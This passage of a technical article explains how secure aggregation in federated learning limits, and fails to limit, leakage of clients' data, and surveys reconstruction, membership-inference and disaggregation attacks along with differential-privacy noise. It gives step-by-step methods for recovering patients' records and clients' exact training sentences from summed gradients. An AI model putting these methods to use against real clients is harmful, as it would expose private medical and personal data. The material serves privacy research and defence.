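The server knows N, so it can divide the sum by N to get exactly the gradient that a single client would send for one batch of N·B examples. If the clients have different numbers of examples, weighting each update by its client's example count gives the same result.

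In a variation on the earlier example, the two patients aged 52 and 32 attend different clinics, and each clinic computes a gradient for its one patient.

| | Age | Blood pressure | Cigarettes | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 16.64 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Clinic 2 | 10.24 | 48 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Sum | 26.88 | 92.8 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Sum divided by its bias entry | 42 | 145 | 5 | |

The server gets the same nonexistent 42-year-old patient as when one clinic averaged both patients. Inverting a sum is therefore the same problem as inverting a large batch. Four hospitals with 32 records each are equivalent to a batch of 128, and 1,000 phones with 20 sentences each to a batch of 20,000.

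The sum also doesn't show which client an example came from. If the two patients swapped clinics, the total would be the same, so the server can't determine from the total alone who treated whom, or whether two recovered examples came from the same client. But the content of a recovered example can still reveal its source. An email may end with its writer's name, and a rare diagnosis may point to the only hospital that treats it.

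The summed update is exactly equivalent to a large-batch gradient only if each client takes a single step. After several local steps, the sum mixes gradients computed at different weights. The equivalence also fails with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a network's internal values using the averages of the current batch, because an example's gradient then depends on which other examples its client holds. Secure aggregation also adds a small rounding error. None of this gives the server a separate update, so the large batch remains a good guide to the problem the server faces.

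### How much a sum hides on average

An early study seemed to show that secure aggregation prevents gradient leakage. Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020), in *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, attacked updates with and without masks. In one test, 40 clients each trained on photographs of one person's face. The attacker could rebuild recognisable faces from the unmasked updates but got nothing from the masked ones. In another test, ten clients trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker guessed whether a given image was in the training data. The guesses were right 66% to 73% of the time without masks and 49% to 50% with them, where 50% is chance.

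However, the attacker in these tests was an eavesdropper who had only one client's masked message. Such a message looks like random numbers to anyone without the masks, so the cryptographic proof predicts that the attack will fail. Choi and colleagues did not test attacks on the unmasked total, which the server has.

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, study the total itself. They measure leakage as mutual information, which is how much learning the total reduces the server's uncertainty about one client's update, on average, in bits. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For a single round in which each client takes one step, they prove that

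information ≤ (d\*/2) · log₂(N/(N − 1)) + C · d\*/((N − 1) · B)

Here d\* is the number of independent directions in which the clients' gradients vary, which can be much smaller than the number of weights, and C is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed.

In the first term, the other clients' updates act as noise. If all the updates are bell-shaped with the same spread, the target contributes 1/N of the total's variation. The term then allows half a bit of leakage per direction with two clients, 0.037 bits with 20, and 0.0007 bits with 1,000. The second term corrects for updates that are not bell-shaped. It shrinks as batches grow, because averages over more examples come closer to a bell curve. For large N, both terms fall roughly in proportion to 1/N.

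Elkordy and colleagues checked this by training a neural network on many simulated rounds to estimate how much information the summed update leaked. With batches of 32 images and more than 20 clients, the sum revealed less than 2% of the information in a client's batch of handwritten digits, and less than 5% for CIFAR-10. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 256 images cut the leak from about 4% on the digits and 12% on CIFAR-10 to below 1% on both.

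When clients trained on all their data before reporting, the figure fell below 0.1%, mostly because the denominator grew. The leak in bits was about the same as before, but Elkordy and colleagues divided it by the information in the client's 1,000 or more images instead of 32.

They also ran the search attack from *Deep Leakage from Gradients* on updates summed over different numbers of clients. As the number of clients grew, the quality of the reconstructed digits declined at nearly the same rate as the mutual information. This test somewhat favours the defence, because the attacker searched for only 32 images, the size of its target's batch, in a sum computed from 32 images per client. Searching for all of the images would have suited the problem better but been much harder.

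The proof rests on two acknowledged assumptions, that all clients draw their data from the same source and that gradients have a convenient statistical form. Earlier work supports the second only for smooth loss functions, which excludes deep networks that use ReLU. For those networks, the evidence is the measurements, and an estimator of this kind can miss information that it has not learned to detect. The downward trend did hold when clients had different kinds of data, including a set of characters in which each client was a different writer.

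An update that leaks only a small percentage of the information in a batch can still reveal a lot about a client. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that a handwritten digit contains 567 bits, so a batch of 32 contains 18,144. The answer to a yes-or-no question about a client is at most one bit, which is less than 0.01% of the batch.

### Telling two updates apart

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, study how well the server can tell which of two updates a client sent. The server knows that the update is either x or x′, and it sees the total from that client and n others.

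Suppose a model has a single weight and one client sent an update of either 3 or 9. The sum of the other clients' updates varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 6, so the two candidates are one standard deviation apart. The best way to guess which one the client sent is to subtract the others' expected sum from the total and pick the nearer candidate. This guess is wrong 31% of the time, so the other clients' updates hide this one fairly well.

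If the model has 100 weights, each with the same gap of 6 and its own independent noise, the weights together put the candidates √100 = 10 standard deviations apart. The server would then be wrong less than once in a million tries, even though each weight alone is weak evidence and reveals no more than before.

In general, the weights' noise can be uneven and correlated. Let V be the covariance matrix of the others' sum, a table of how much each entry varies and how much entries vary together. The distance between the two candidates is then

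Δ = √((x − x′)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x′))

V⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the others' updates vary little. If the sum of the others' updates follows a normal distribution, which becomes a good approximation as clients join, Δ determines how accurate the best possible test is. When that test is set so that the server is as likely to mistake x for x′ as x′ for x, each error rate is 31% at Δ = 1, about 7% at Δ = 3 and 0.5% at Δ = 5.2.

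Ngo and colleagues then show that Δ must be large for some pair of updates when the number of weights in the model, d, is much larger than the number of clients. Their argument has three steps.

1. Suppose no update is longer than r√d, so that its entries have a typical size of at most r. The total variance of the others' sum, added over all its entries, is then at most n · r² · d.
2. This variance is spread over d directions, so in at least one direction it is no more than the average, n · r². The standard deviation there is at most r√n.
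3. Two updates of the greatest allowed length that point opposite ways along this direction are 2r√d apart.

Dividing the gap by the noise gives

Δ ≥ 2r√d / (r√n) = 2√(d/n)

The size r cancels, so shrinking all the updates does not help. For a model with 210 weights and 89 other clients, the bound is 2√(210/89), or about 3.1. At that distance, both error rates are about 6%. Ngo and colleagues cite a scale on which two error rates of 7% already count as not private.

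The bound falls to 1 only when n = 4d, which means four other clients for every weight in the model.

| Model | Weights | Other clients | Lower bound on Δ | Other clients for a bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records (ADULT) | 210 | 89 | 3.1 | 840 |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 7,850 | 89 | 18.8 | 31,400 |
| A small modern network | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 4,000,000 |

No round of training on phones comes near the last figure. Even 4d clients would not guarantee privacy, because the formula is a lower bound and the actual worst pair can be further apart. Splitting the model into smaller pieces, each with its own secure sum, does not help either, because the server can combine what it learns from the pieces.

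Ngo and colleagues tested the attack on the first two models in the table, both single-layer networks. They divided the data evenly among 100 clients and had 60, 70 or 90 of them take part in a first round of training. The server simulated 25,000 client updates to learn what the noise looks like. It then searched a set of simulated updates (5,000 for ADULT and 1,000 for EMNIST) for the pair with the greatest Δ, and tried to tell which of the two was in the total.

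On ADULT, both error rates could be as low as 0.005 at the same time, and on EMNIST, which used a larger model, they were lower still. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 made little difference. An error rate of 0.005 corresponds to a Δ of about 5.2 if the noise is Gaussian, which is consistent with a lower bound of 3.1.

Some conditions of this test made the attack harder. The test used only the first round, before the server had earlier totals to draw on, and the clients' data were independent, which is the best case for privacy. Other conditions made the attack easier. The server could simulate training on data like the clients' own and knew both candidates exactly, and Ngo and colleagues left out the rounding that secure aggregation requires, which can improve privacy.

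The attack is also narrower than the term "membership inference" suggests, because the server only decides which of two complete updates a client sent. An ADULT client in this test holds about 300 people's records, and two updates that differ in only one of those records would be much closer together than the pairs the server picked. The result therefore does not show that the server can tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. It applies to a case where the server has two complete files and is used to determine which one a clinic trained on.

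### Why both results can be true

Elkordy et al. and Ngo et al. both treat the other clients' updates as noise that hides the target's. They seem to disagree because they ask different questions.

If the updates are normally distributed with equal variance in all d directions, the first term of Elkordy and colleagues' bound is about 0.72 · d/n bits when n is large, and Ngo and colleagues' worst pair has a Δ² of at least 4 · d/n. With 210 weights and 89 other clients, the total reveals about 1.7 bits of a client's update. That is far too little to reconstruct a few hundred census records, but more than the single bit needed to choose between two candidates.

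An average can also hide large differences between clients. If all but one are typical, the average leak may be tiny even though the sum fully exposes the unusual client. Elkordy and colleagues describe such a case. Three clients' updates are zero in the same entries, and the fourth client's two candidate updates differ in exactly those entries. The other updates add no noise there, so the server can tell the candidates apart with certainty. Something similar happens when only one phone in the round has typed an unusual surname. Elkordy and colleagues therefore concede that a sum cannot give a worst-case guarantee like that of differential privacy, but they consider such cases unlikely when clients' data come from the same source.

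Ngo and colleagues' experiment weakens that reassurance but does not refute it. They found highly distinguishable pairs among ordinary simulated updates, without any contrived pattern of zeros. But 5,000 updates form about 12.5 million pairs, and the server chose the most distinguishable. The test shows that normal training produces such pairs, but not how often a given client's update would belong to one.

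Two updates picked at random would be harder to tell apart. Under the same assumptions, their Δ is typically about √(2d/n), which is 2.2 for the ADULT figures and gives error rates of about 14%. So even on ordinary updates, a server with two candidates does much better than chance when the model varies in more directions than there are clients, but not when there are fewer directions or many more clients.

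### Searching for images

A server that has no candidates must reconstruct the examples from the total, and experts disagree about how practical this is. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. Secure aggregation would have done little to protect the two providers from each other, since each could subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's. Swedish regulators have since become more open to federated learning where the parties assess the risks properly.

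*SoK* (2025), a review of gradient inversion presented at the USENIX Security conference, concludes that the attacks are "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". It finds that they are inherently limited by how clients train in practice, that their success depends heavily on the model, and that simple processing of the gradients can stop them.

Valadi and colleagues' tests on image models support this for attacks that search for a matching input. They gave the attacker an update computed from one image, along with the correct label, and turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training. With full-size photographs, the attacker recovered a partly recognisable image from only one of the five modern classifiers they tested, Swin-T. The attacker got traces of colour from two others and noise from the remaining two, and got nothing usable from three object detectors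 when clients trained them in the normal way.

Small design choices had large effects. In ResNet-18, an older image network, the attacker could recover recognisable structure when normalisation came before each convolution, but got only a meaningless picture when it came after. To find out why attacks fail, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise towards the true image. At each step, they checked whether moving towards the image improved the gradient match more than moving in a random direction. For the detectors, a random direction usually did better, so the gradient match could not guide a search from noise to the image.

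A batch of one is the easiest case for such a search, so adding clients should only make it harder. A single sum over many clients therefore probably protects strongly against this kind of attack. The finding does not extend to attackers who have a generative model of the kind of images the clients hold, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether it applies to other kinds of data.

Methods for reconstructing training inputs from gradients are still improving. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros, 2026) narrows the search by using a property of fully connected layers. With the right scaling, such a layer's gradient is a mixture of the layer's inputs in proportions that add up to one, which rules out many candidate inputs. This constraint improved reconstructions substantially in some settings. The attacker also did not need to know the exact batch size,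 because a moderately high guess generally worked as well or better. A server that doesn't know how many examples are in a sum could therefore use a moderately high guess.

### Subtracting examples one at a time

Attacks that calculate inputs directly are a bigger threat to summed updates because they do not have to search for the inputs starting from random noise. The simplest is the division that exposed the 52-year-old patient. In a large batch, it recovers an example only if no other example activates the same ReLU unit, and most examples have no such unit.

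Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, get further by removing each example once they find it. Suppose patient A alone activates unit 1, patients A and B activate unit 2, and patients B and C activate unit 3.

1. The server divides the gradients at unit 1 and gets A's record.
2. It runs this record through its own copy of the model with each possible label, and keeps the label that reproduces the bias gradient it observed. If no label does, the "record" is a blend of several patients and the server discards it.
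3. It computes A's full gradient and subtracts it from the total. Now only B is left at unit 2.
4. It divides at unit 2 to get B, subtracts B from the total, and divides at unit 3 to get C.

The check in step 2 is essential because subtracting a false record would corrupt every later step. It also lets the server identify which reconstructions are genuine without seeing the original data.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested this on a two-layer network whose first layer had 1,000 units. The server did not tamper with the model, which had ordinary random starting weights. These are the shares of examples it recovered exactly:

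| Examples in the batch | ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Phone motion data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 48.4% | 100% |
| 128 | 94.7% | 66.6% | 1.7% | 47.5% |
| 256 | 17.5% | 21.5% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Each batch in the test came from one client, but because of the equivalence, the figures should also apply to sums. For photographs, an attacker would recover nearly all the images from four clients with 32 images each, about a sixth from eight such clients, and less than 1% from 32. Recovery falls sharply as clients are added because the process needs an example to start from, and each subtraction has to uncover another. No unit can reveal more than one example, so a layer of 1,000 units could never reveal more than 1,000 examples.

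SPEAR++, the previous best exact attack for a server that does not tamper, reconstructed batches of at most about 65 examples at the same width and failed at 150.

The examples that a large sum fails to protect tend to be unusual ones. In one batch of 256 photographs, the attack recovered 61 images in five passes and then stalled. Most were atypical, for example unusually dark, because an unusual example is more likely to be the only one that activates some unit. A medical record with extreme readings would likewise be easier to recover than one with average readings, and the patient would be easier to identify from it.

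The attack requires each client to take one gradient step and the network to start with a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, which most image networks lack. The experiments used 64-bit arithmetic, but secure aggregation rounds each entry, to 16 bits in Bonawitz and colleagues' main example. Rounding errors could carry over from one subtraction to the next and end the process earlier.

### Recovering text from a sum

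Language models are more exposed than image networks because text consists of tokens from a known list, and an attacker can test those tokens one by one. In many models, the sum also reveals which tokens the clients used, as in the keyboard example, but not which client used which token.

Putting the tokens back in order is the hard part. DAGER, a strong attack from 2024, checks whether a token fits the directions in which the first layer's gradient varies. Each token in the batch adds at most one direction. A model whose internal vectors have 768 entries allows only 768 directions, so once a batch contains about that many tokens, every token in the vocabulary seems to fit and the check is useless. A sum over several clients easily includes more tokens than that.

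*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets past this limit with another form of subtraction. The attacker, an honest-but-curious client, compares the shared model before and after a round to get the average update, then subtracts its own contribution. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because every client receives the new model. The server also has the same sum. The attack repeats four steps.

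1. List the tokens that appear in the sum.
2. Build candidate sentences from them one token at a time, preferring continuations that match the gradient of the output layer and that the language model itself finds plausible.
3. Compute each candidate's gradient and check that it appears in the sum at about the same strength for at least three of the sentence's tokens, including one near the end.
4. Subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences and start again with what is left.

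In one test, four clients each trained a 160-million-parameter model on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51, and the subtractions found the other 49. The earlier attacks that Shrikanth and colleagues ran for comparison recovered no complete sentence in any test.

The same study gives direct evidence that a sum behaves like a large batch. The researchers varied the number of clients while holding the batch size fixed, then did the reverse. With 512 short sentences in the sum, the attacker recovered about the same share whether they came from 64 clients with 8 sentences each (43.2%) or 4 clients with 128 each (40.8%).

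Recovery fell towards zero as the number of tokens grew much larger than the width of the model's internal vectors. The good results came from sums with up to about four times as many tokens as the width, or about 3,000 tokens for a width of 768. A thousand phones with 20 sentences each would far exceed this limit, but a few hospitals fine-tuning a model on a few dozen short notes each might not. A wider model raises the limit, and the largest model tested, with six billion parameters, had a width of 4,096.

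The attack works fully only on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which two parts of each block run in parallel. A reduced version works on other models but makes more mistakes. In tests on emails, recovery was complete for sentences of up to 48 tokens but dropped sharply at 96 tokens, where a third of the sentences the attacker accepted were wrong. Limiting the size of the gradients did not stop the attack, but adding noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. Because the attack is so sensitive to noise, the rounding in secure aggregation may also weaken it.

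An attacker may not need to recover most of the text. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a server that reconstructed text from only 5% to 20% of clients' gradients learned enough to plant hidden advertisements in a medical question-answering model. However, the server could see each client's gradients separately, which secure aggregation would have prevented.

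## What repeated sums and the finished model reveal, and how added noise limits it

Secure aggregation protects each sum separately, but training produces hundreds or thousands of sums and then a finished model. When the same few dozen clients take part repeatedly in different groupings, a server can combine the sums to learn about individual clients. This is far harder with millions of phones that each take part only a few times. The finished model leaks as much as it would without masking, because masking does not change it. Clients can limit both leaks by adding noise before they mask their updates, but noise reduces accuracy, especially in small groups.

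### Three sums, three unknowns

Suppose the same three clients keep their updates of 3, 5 and 9 for three rounds, and a different client is absent each time.

| Round | Clients taking part | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 12 |

Each client appears twice, so the three sums add up to twice the total of the three updates. They add up to 34, so the total is 17. Client 3 missed round 1, so its update is 17 − 8 = 9, and the same subtraction gives 3 and 5 for the others. Through this process, called disaggregation, the server has recovered every update even though the masks worked perfectly in each round.

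A real update has one number per weight, but the same clients are absent for every weight, so the server can solve the same equations for each one. In matrix form,

S = P · G

S holds the sums, one row per round, and G holds the updates, one row per client. P has a 1 where a client took part in a round and a 0 where it did not. The solution for G is unique if no column of P is a combination of the others, which requires at least as many rounds as clients. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler and colleagues, 2021) shows that N rounds are almost always enough for N clients if the server picks a fixed share of them at random each round.

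### Working out who took part

In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, the server knows who took part, so it already has P. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who has the sums but not the lists of participants, such as an intruder with access to some of the server's records.

Each client's attendance is a column of zeros and ones, such as 1, 0, 1 for client 1 in the example. If the clients' updates are all different enough, every true column must be a combination of the columns of S, which rules out most candidate columns. But the number of candidates doubles with each round, and an earlier method could handle only about 30 rounds. The sums also do not show which column belongs to which client.

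Lam and colleagues narrow the search with device analytics. Companies that run federated learning log how often each device trains, partly to make sure training does not drain its battery. If the log shows that a phone trained three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10, the attacker can discard every column with different counts.

They tested this on simulated updates, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round and an attendance count for every ten rounds. With 1,024 clients, the attack recovered every attendance record from 2,048 sums. With 4,096 sums, it still recovered 99% of the records when 60% of the counts were missing.

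Lam and colleagues then tried to reconstruct images from the separated updates, using the search from *Deep Leakage from Gradients* and one image per client. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for reconstructions closer to the original. The score was 36.5 for one client's gradient, 18.8 for a sum over two clients and 6.1 for a sum over 32. Disaggregation recovered each client's exact gradient, so the reconstructions were as good as those from the single-client attack.

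### Updates that change and clients that seldom return

These results assume that the server keeps the model fixed for many rounds, so each client sends nearly the same update every time. An honest-but-curious server would not do this. In normal training the model changes every round, and the updates change with it.

Suppose client 1's update has fallen from 3 to 1 by round 3. The third sum is then 10, and the same equations give updates of 2, 6 and 8. The server gets client 1's average right but is wrong about clients 2 and 3, even though their updates did not change.

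Lam and colleagues also tested an honest server that updates the model every round, with 100 clients and 200 rounds. The attack recovered every attendance record when clients took up to 16 steps before reporting, between 30% and 52% of them at 32 steps, and none at 64. With a learning rate ten times higher, it usually failed even when clients trained only briefly.

Updates change less once a model has nearly finished training. So and colleagues tested this late stage with 40 clients, eight of which took part in each round. From 40 sums, they estimated each client's trained weights with an average squared error of 0.17% of the weights' squared length, or about 4% of their length. That error could be as large as the update itself, because a client's trained weights differ only slightly from the shared weights it started with.

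Disaggregation also requires clients to return often, but phones do not. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google trained a Japanese Gboard model over 38 days in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. In total, 8.5 million different phones contributed, an average of 2.3 times each. The server would therefore have only 3,000 equations for 8.5 million unknowns, which is too few to solve.

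A few dozen hospitals could easily train for more rounds than there are hospitals. If all of them take part every time, every sum covers the same group and the server cannot separate their contributions. The risk arises when hospitals miss rounds or the server selects a different group each time.

### Keeping clients in fixed teams

So and colleagues propose restricting which clients can take part together. The server divides the clients into permanent teams of T clients, and in each round either a whole team takes part or none of it does. With eight clients in teams of two and four clients per round, the server can choose any two of the four teams, which gives six possible groups.

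Members of a team always appear together in the sums, so no combination of the sums lets the server isolate fewer than T updates, even if the updates never change. Any selection rule with this guarantee must divide the clients into teams, as So and colleagues also prove.

The drawback is that one absent phone excludes its whole team. If each phone is unavailable 30% of the time, a team of three is complete 34% of the time, but a team of 12 only 1.4%. Experiments by So and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 120 clients, 12 per round, and absence rates between 10% and 50%.

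| Team size | Accuracy, similar data on every client | Accuracy, mostly one class per client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| 6 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| 12 | 55.7% | 37.7% |

Teams of three or six did not reduce accuracy here. They did slightly better than random selection when clients had different data, probably because the server also favoured clients that had taken part least often. Random selection with the same preference reached 47.9%.

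Grouping clients into teams guarantees that each client's update is hidden in a sum over at least one whole team, but it doesn't limit what that sum reveals. With teams of six, a server that sees sums over 12 clients may still be able to isolate a sum over six, which is easier to attack. A phone that drops out halfway through a run breaks up its team, because Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol still gives the server the sum of the remaining updates. To keep the guarantee, the other clients would have to refuse to finish the run.

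### Inferring one fact about each client

An attacker often wants to know only one thing about a client, such as whether a particular photograph is in its training data. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) show in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* that the server can learn this without recovering the client's whole update.

Suppose a detector scores an update by doubling its first entry and subtracting its second. Client A's update, (3, 1), scores 5, and client B's, (1, 4), scores −2. The server sees only the sum of the updates, (4, 5), which scores 3, the same as the sum of the two scores. This equality holds for any detector that takes a weighted sum of an update's entries, and an attack called PROLIN relies on it.

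1. The server simulates updates on data of its own, half of them with the target photograph and half without, and trains a detector to tell them apart. It trains a new detector for each round.
2. It applies each round's detector to that round's sum, which gives the total score of the clients that took part.
3. It uses the attendance records to estimate each client's average score, giving more weight to rounds in which the detector worked well.
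4. It finds the assignment of "has the photograph" and "does not" that best explains the scores.

The server estimates one number per client instead of tens of thousands, so fewer errors accumulate. Clients also cannot detect the attack, because the server follows the protocol throughout.

In the main tests, 50 clients trained for 300 rounds with ten in each round, and five clients had the target photograph. Accusing all 50 clients would give an F1 score of 0.18. PROLIN's best F1 scores in two of the settings were 0.79 and 0.86. It needed about 100 rounds, or two per client.

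Disaggregating the whole update sometimes did better briefly. In one setting it reached 0.83 after 20 rounds but then fell quickly, and a real attacker would not know when to stop. Kerkouche and colleagues also used both methods to find clients that were sabotaging the model, which secure aggregation would otherwise help hide. Across the main tests, all with 50 clients, the lowest score was 0.69 for PROLIN and 0.56 for full disaggregation. In another test with 200 clients, full disaggregation scored 0.21 at finding one kind of saboteur.

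The conditions suited the attacker. A client took part about 60 times on average and trained on all its data each time, so the photograph affected every update it sent. The server also had a tenth of the original dataset for its simulations. The attack became less accurate when there were more clients. It also became less accurate when clients had more images, because one photograph then changed the update less. Even so, the attack needs much less information from the sums than full disaggregation does, so changes in updates from round to round are not reliable protection for groups of a few dozen returning clients.

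### What the finished model gives away

Apart from small rounding errors, secure aggregation produces the same model that the server would have produced from unmasked updates, so the masks do not make it harder to infer anything from that model. This is consistent with Bonawitz and colleagues' proof, which allows the server to learn the sums, because the final weights are computed from those sums. If a keyboard model completes "my door code is" with the digits that one person typed, it reveals that person's code even if the masks fully hid their update.

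Many more people can attack a finished model than can attack the sums. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attackers who have the weights from those who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Either kind can train models on similar data to learn how a model's outputs differ between examples it was trained on and new ones. A simpler attack guesses that an example was in the training data if, for instance, the model's confidence on it exceeds a threshold. Clients can do more than outsiders because they also receive many earlier versions of the model.

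Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026), in *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, measured membership inference with and without secure aggregation. They used blood-cell data from 261 people, 162 of whom had lupus, to find patterns of gene activity that vary from person to person. Each site summarizes the patterns in its own patients, and a coordinator merges the summaries and releases the result. To infer whether someone was in the study, an attacker who has that person's gene data tests how well the patterns reconstruct it, because they tend to fit participants better than other people.

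The attack's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.906 when the attacker saw each site's summary and 0.609 when it saw only the merged result. The AUC fell because the merged result covers more people than each site's summary. A single site's unprotected summary gave an AUC of 0.98 with 20 patients and 0.61 with 130. Secure aggregation protects small sites by combining their patients' data with data from other sites, but it cannot lower the AUC below 0.609 because the remaining leakage comes from the result that the sites meant to release.

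The released patterns could also be used to predict a person's sex (AUC 0.65) and self-reported ancestry (AUC 0.81) from their gene data. Faes and colleagues modelled secure aggregation in these tests instead of running it. Their merging step, as written, uses each site's summary separately, so a real system would have to sum larger matrices computed from the summaries.

### A share of the noise from every client

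Differential privacy limits what both the sums and the finished model reveal. The strict form that covered the randomised labels does not fit bell-shaped noise, which can produce rare outcomes that break the e^ε limit. The usual form makes a small allowance for them, δ, and requires for any set of possible outcomes that

P(outcome with the person) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome without) + δ

The same must hold with "with" and "without" exchanged. In federated learning, "one person's data" can mean everything a client contributes.

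The guarantee also covers anything someone later computes from the noisy results without going back to the data. If every sum is noisy enough, the guarantee therefore covers both the finished model, which the server computes from those sums, and any attempt at disaggregation. Each round a client joins uses up more of its privacy budget, so the final figure has to account for all of the client's rounds.

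To decide how much noise to add, the clients need a limit on how much any one of them can change the sum, so each client shrinks its update if it is longer than a fixed length c. *DisAgg* describes three ways to add the noise. Suppose there are 100 clients and the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 10 in each entry.

| Who adds the noise | Noise per client | Noise in the sum | Who could still see too much |
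|---|---|---|---|
| The server | 0 | 10 | The server, which has the exact sum |
| Each client, the full amount | 10 | 100 | Nobody |
| Each client, a share | 1 | 10 | Anyone who gets past the masks |

The variances of independent noise add up, so if each of n clients adds noise with variance σ², the sum of their updates has noise with variance nσ². In the third row, each of 100 clients adds noise with variance 1, so the noise in the sum has variance 100 and standard deviation √100 = 10. When every client adds the full amount, a variance of 100, the noise in the sum has variance 100 · 100 = 10,000 and standard deviation 100.

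The second option is called local differential privacy. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) notes that Google, Apple and Microsoft use it to collect statistics from devices. It requires little trust, but *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) points out that it is provably limited. Here it puts ten times as much noise in the sum as the other two options.

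The third, distributed differential privacy, adds as little noise to the sum as a trusted server would, but the server never has the exact sum. It depends on secure aggregation, since one client's share of the noise hides very little by itself. If someone later breaks the masks on a recorded update, the only protection left is that client's noise, which has a standard deviation of only 1.

### When some clients add no noise

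Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, work out the guarantee. They use concentrated differential privacy, a version suited to bell-shaped noise that measures privacy loss with a single number, ρ. Ignoring small corrections for rounding,

ρ ≈ c² / (2nσ²)

A lower ρ means more privacy, and n is the number of trustworthy clients. With c = 10 and 100 such clients each adding noise with variance 1, ρ is 100/200 = 0.5. If some clients add no noise, the noise from the others has to protect everyone.

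| Clients that add noise | Standard deviation of the noise in the sum | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 75 | 8.7 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 |

If a client tells the server what noise it added, the server can subtract that noise, so it gives no protection. When a phone drops out, its share of the noise is missing from the total. A malicious server could also fill a round with fake clients that add no noise.

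The system can allow for this by relying on noise from fewer clients than it expects. If it plans for only 50 of the 100 to add noise, each client adds noise with a variance of 2. When all 100 do so, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 14.1, 41% more than necessary.

### Noise in whole numbers

Secure aggregation works with whole numbers that wrap around, such as 0 to 99, but ordinary bell-shaped noise includes fractions. If each client added such noise and then rounded, the server would receive a sum of rounded numbers, and a privacy proof about the unrounded noisy sum would not cover it. Kairouz and colleagues therefore have each client round first and then add whole-number noise.

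1. The client shrinks its update to length c if necessary, then rescales it so that one rounding step equals 1.
2. It applies a random rotation that all the clients share, which spreads the update evenly over its entries so that none is very large.
3. It rounds each entry up or down at random, so that the result is right on average. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 with a probability of 70%. Rounding can make the update longer, and a longer update needs more noise, so the client tries again if the result exceeds a set length.
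4. It adds noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, which produces only whole numbers, with probabilities that follow a bell curve.
5. It wraps the result around and masks it.

The server adds up the masked updates, then reverses the rotation and the scaling.

A sum of discrete Gaussians does not quite follow a discrete Gaussian distribution, and the proof has to account for the difference, which matters only when each client's share of the noise is very small. For a model with a million weights, Kairouz and colleagues' formula adds about 0.5 to √(2ρ) if each share has a standard deviation of one rounding step, and less than a trillionth if the standard deviation is two steps.

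Noise also makes wrapping harder to avoid. Suppose the server reads totals from 51 to 99 as negative numbers. A true total of 48 with noise of 5 becomes 53, which the server reads as −47. The error is large, but the privacy guarantee still holds because the total was already noisy when it wrapped. Finer rounding steps reduce the rounding error but use up more of the available range, so wrapping becomes more likely unless each entry gets more bits. Kairouz and colleagues found that 16 bits per entry were enough to nearly match the accuracy of ordinary noise added by a trusted server.

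### Current privacy budgets

Google's latest figures show a large system gaining privacy without losing accuracy. Daly and colleagues compared a new English model for Gboard with the one then in use, giving each to 3.5 million devices. The older model had a ρ of 0.641 and the new one 0.215, where a lower ρ means stronger privacy. Users typed equally fast with both and changed about the same proportion of the suggested words.

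Kairouz and colleagues give a formula that converts ρ into the more familiar ε:

ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

With δ set at one in ten billion, ε is at most 8.3 for the older model and 4.7 for the new one. Ignoring δ, one phone's data could make some outcome up to about 4,000 times more likely with the older model and about 100 times with the new one. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leakage may be far lower, but even a budget of 0.215 does not rule out a successful attack by a determined attacker.

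The improvement came mostly from controlling how often each phone returned. Over 5,000 rounds, a phone could take part up to eight times in the old system, at least 561 rounds apart, and up to three times in the new one, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For a ρ of 0.232, the old system would have needed noise with a standard deviation of 9.54 times the length limit c, while the new one needed 5.16 times c.

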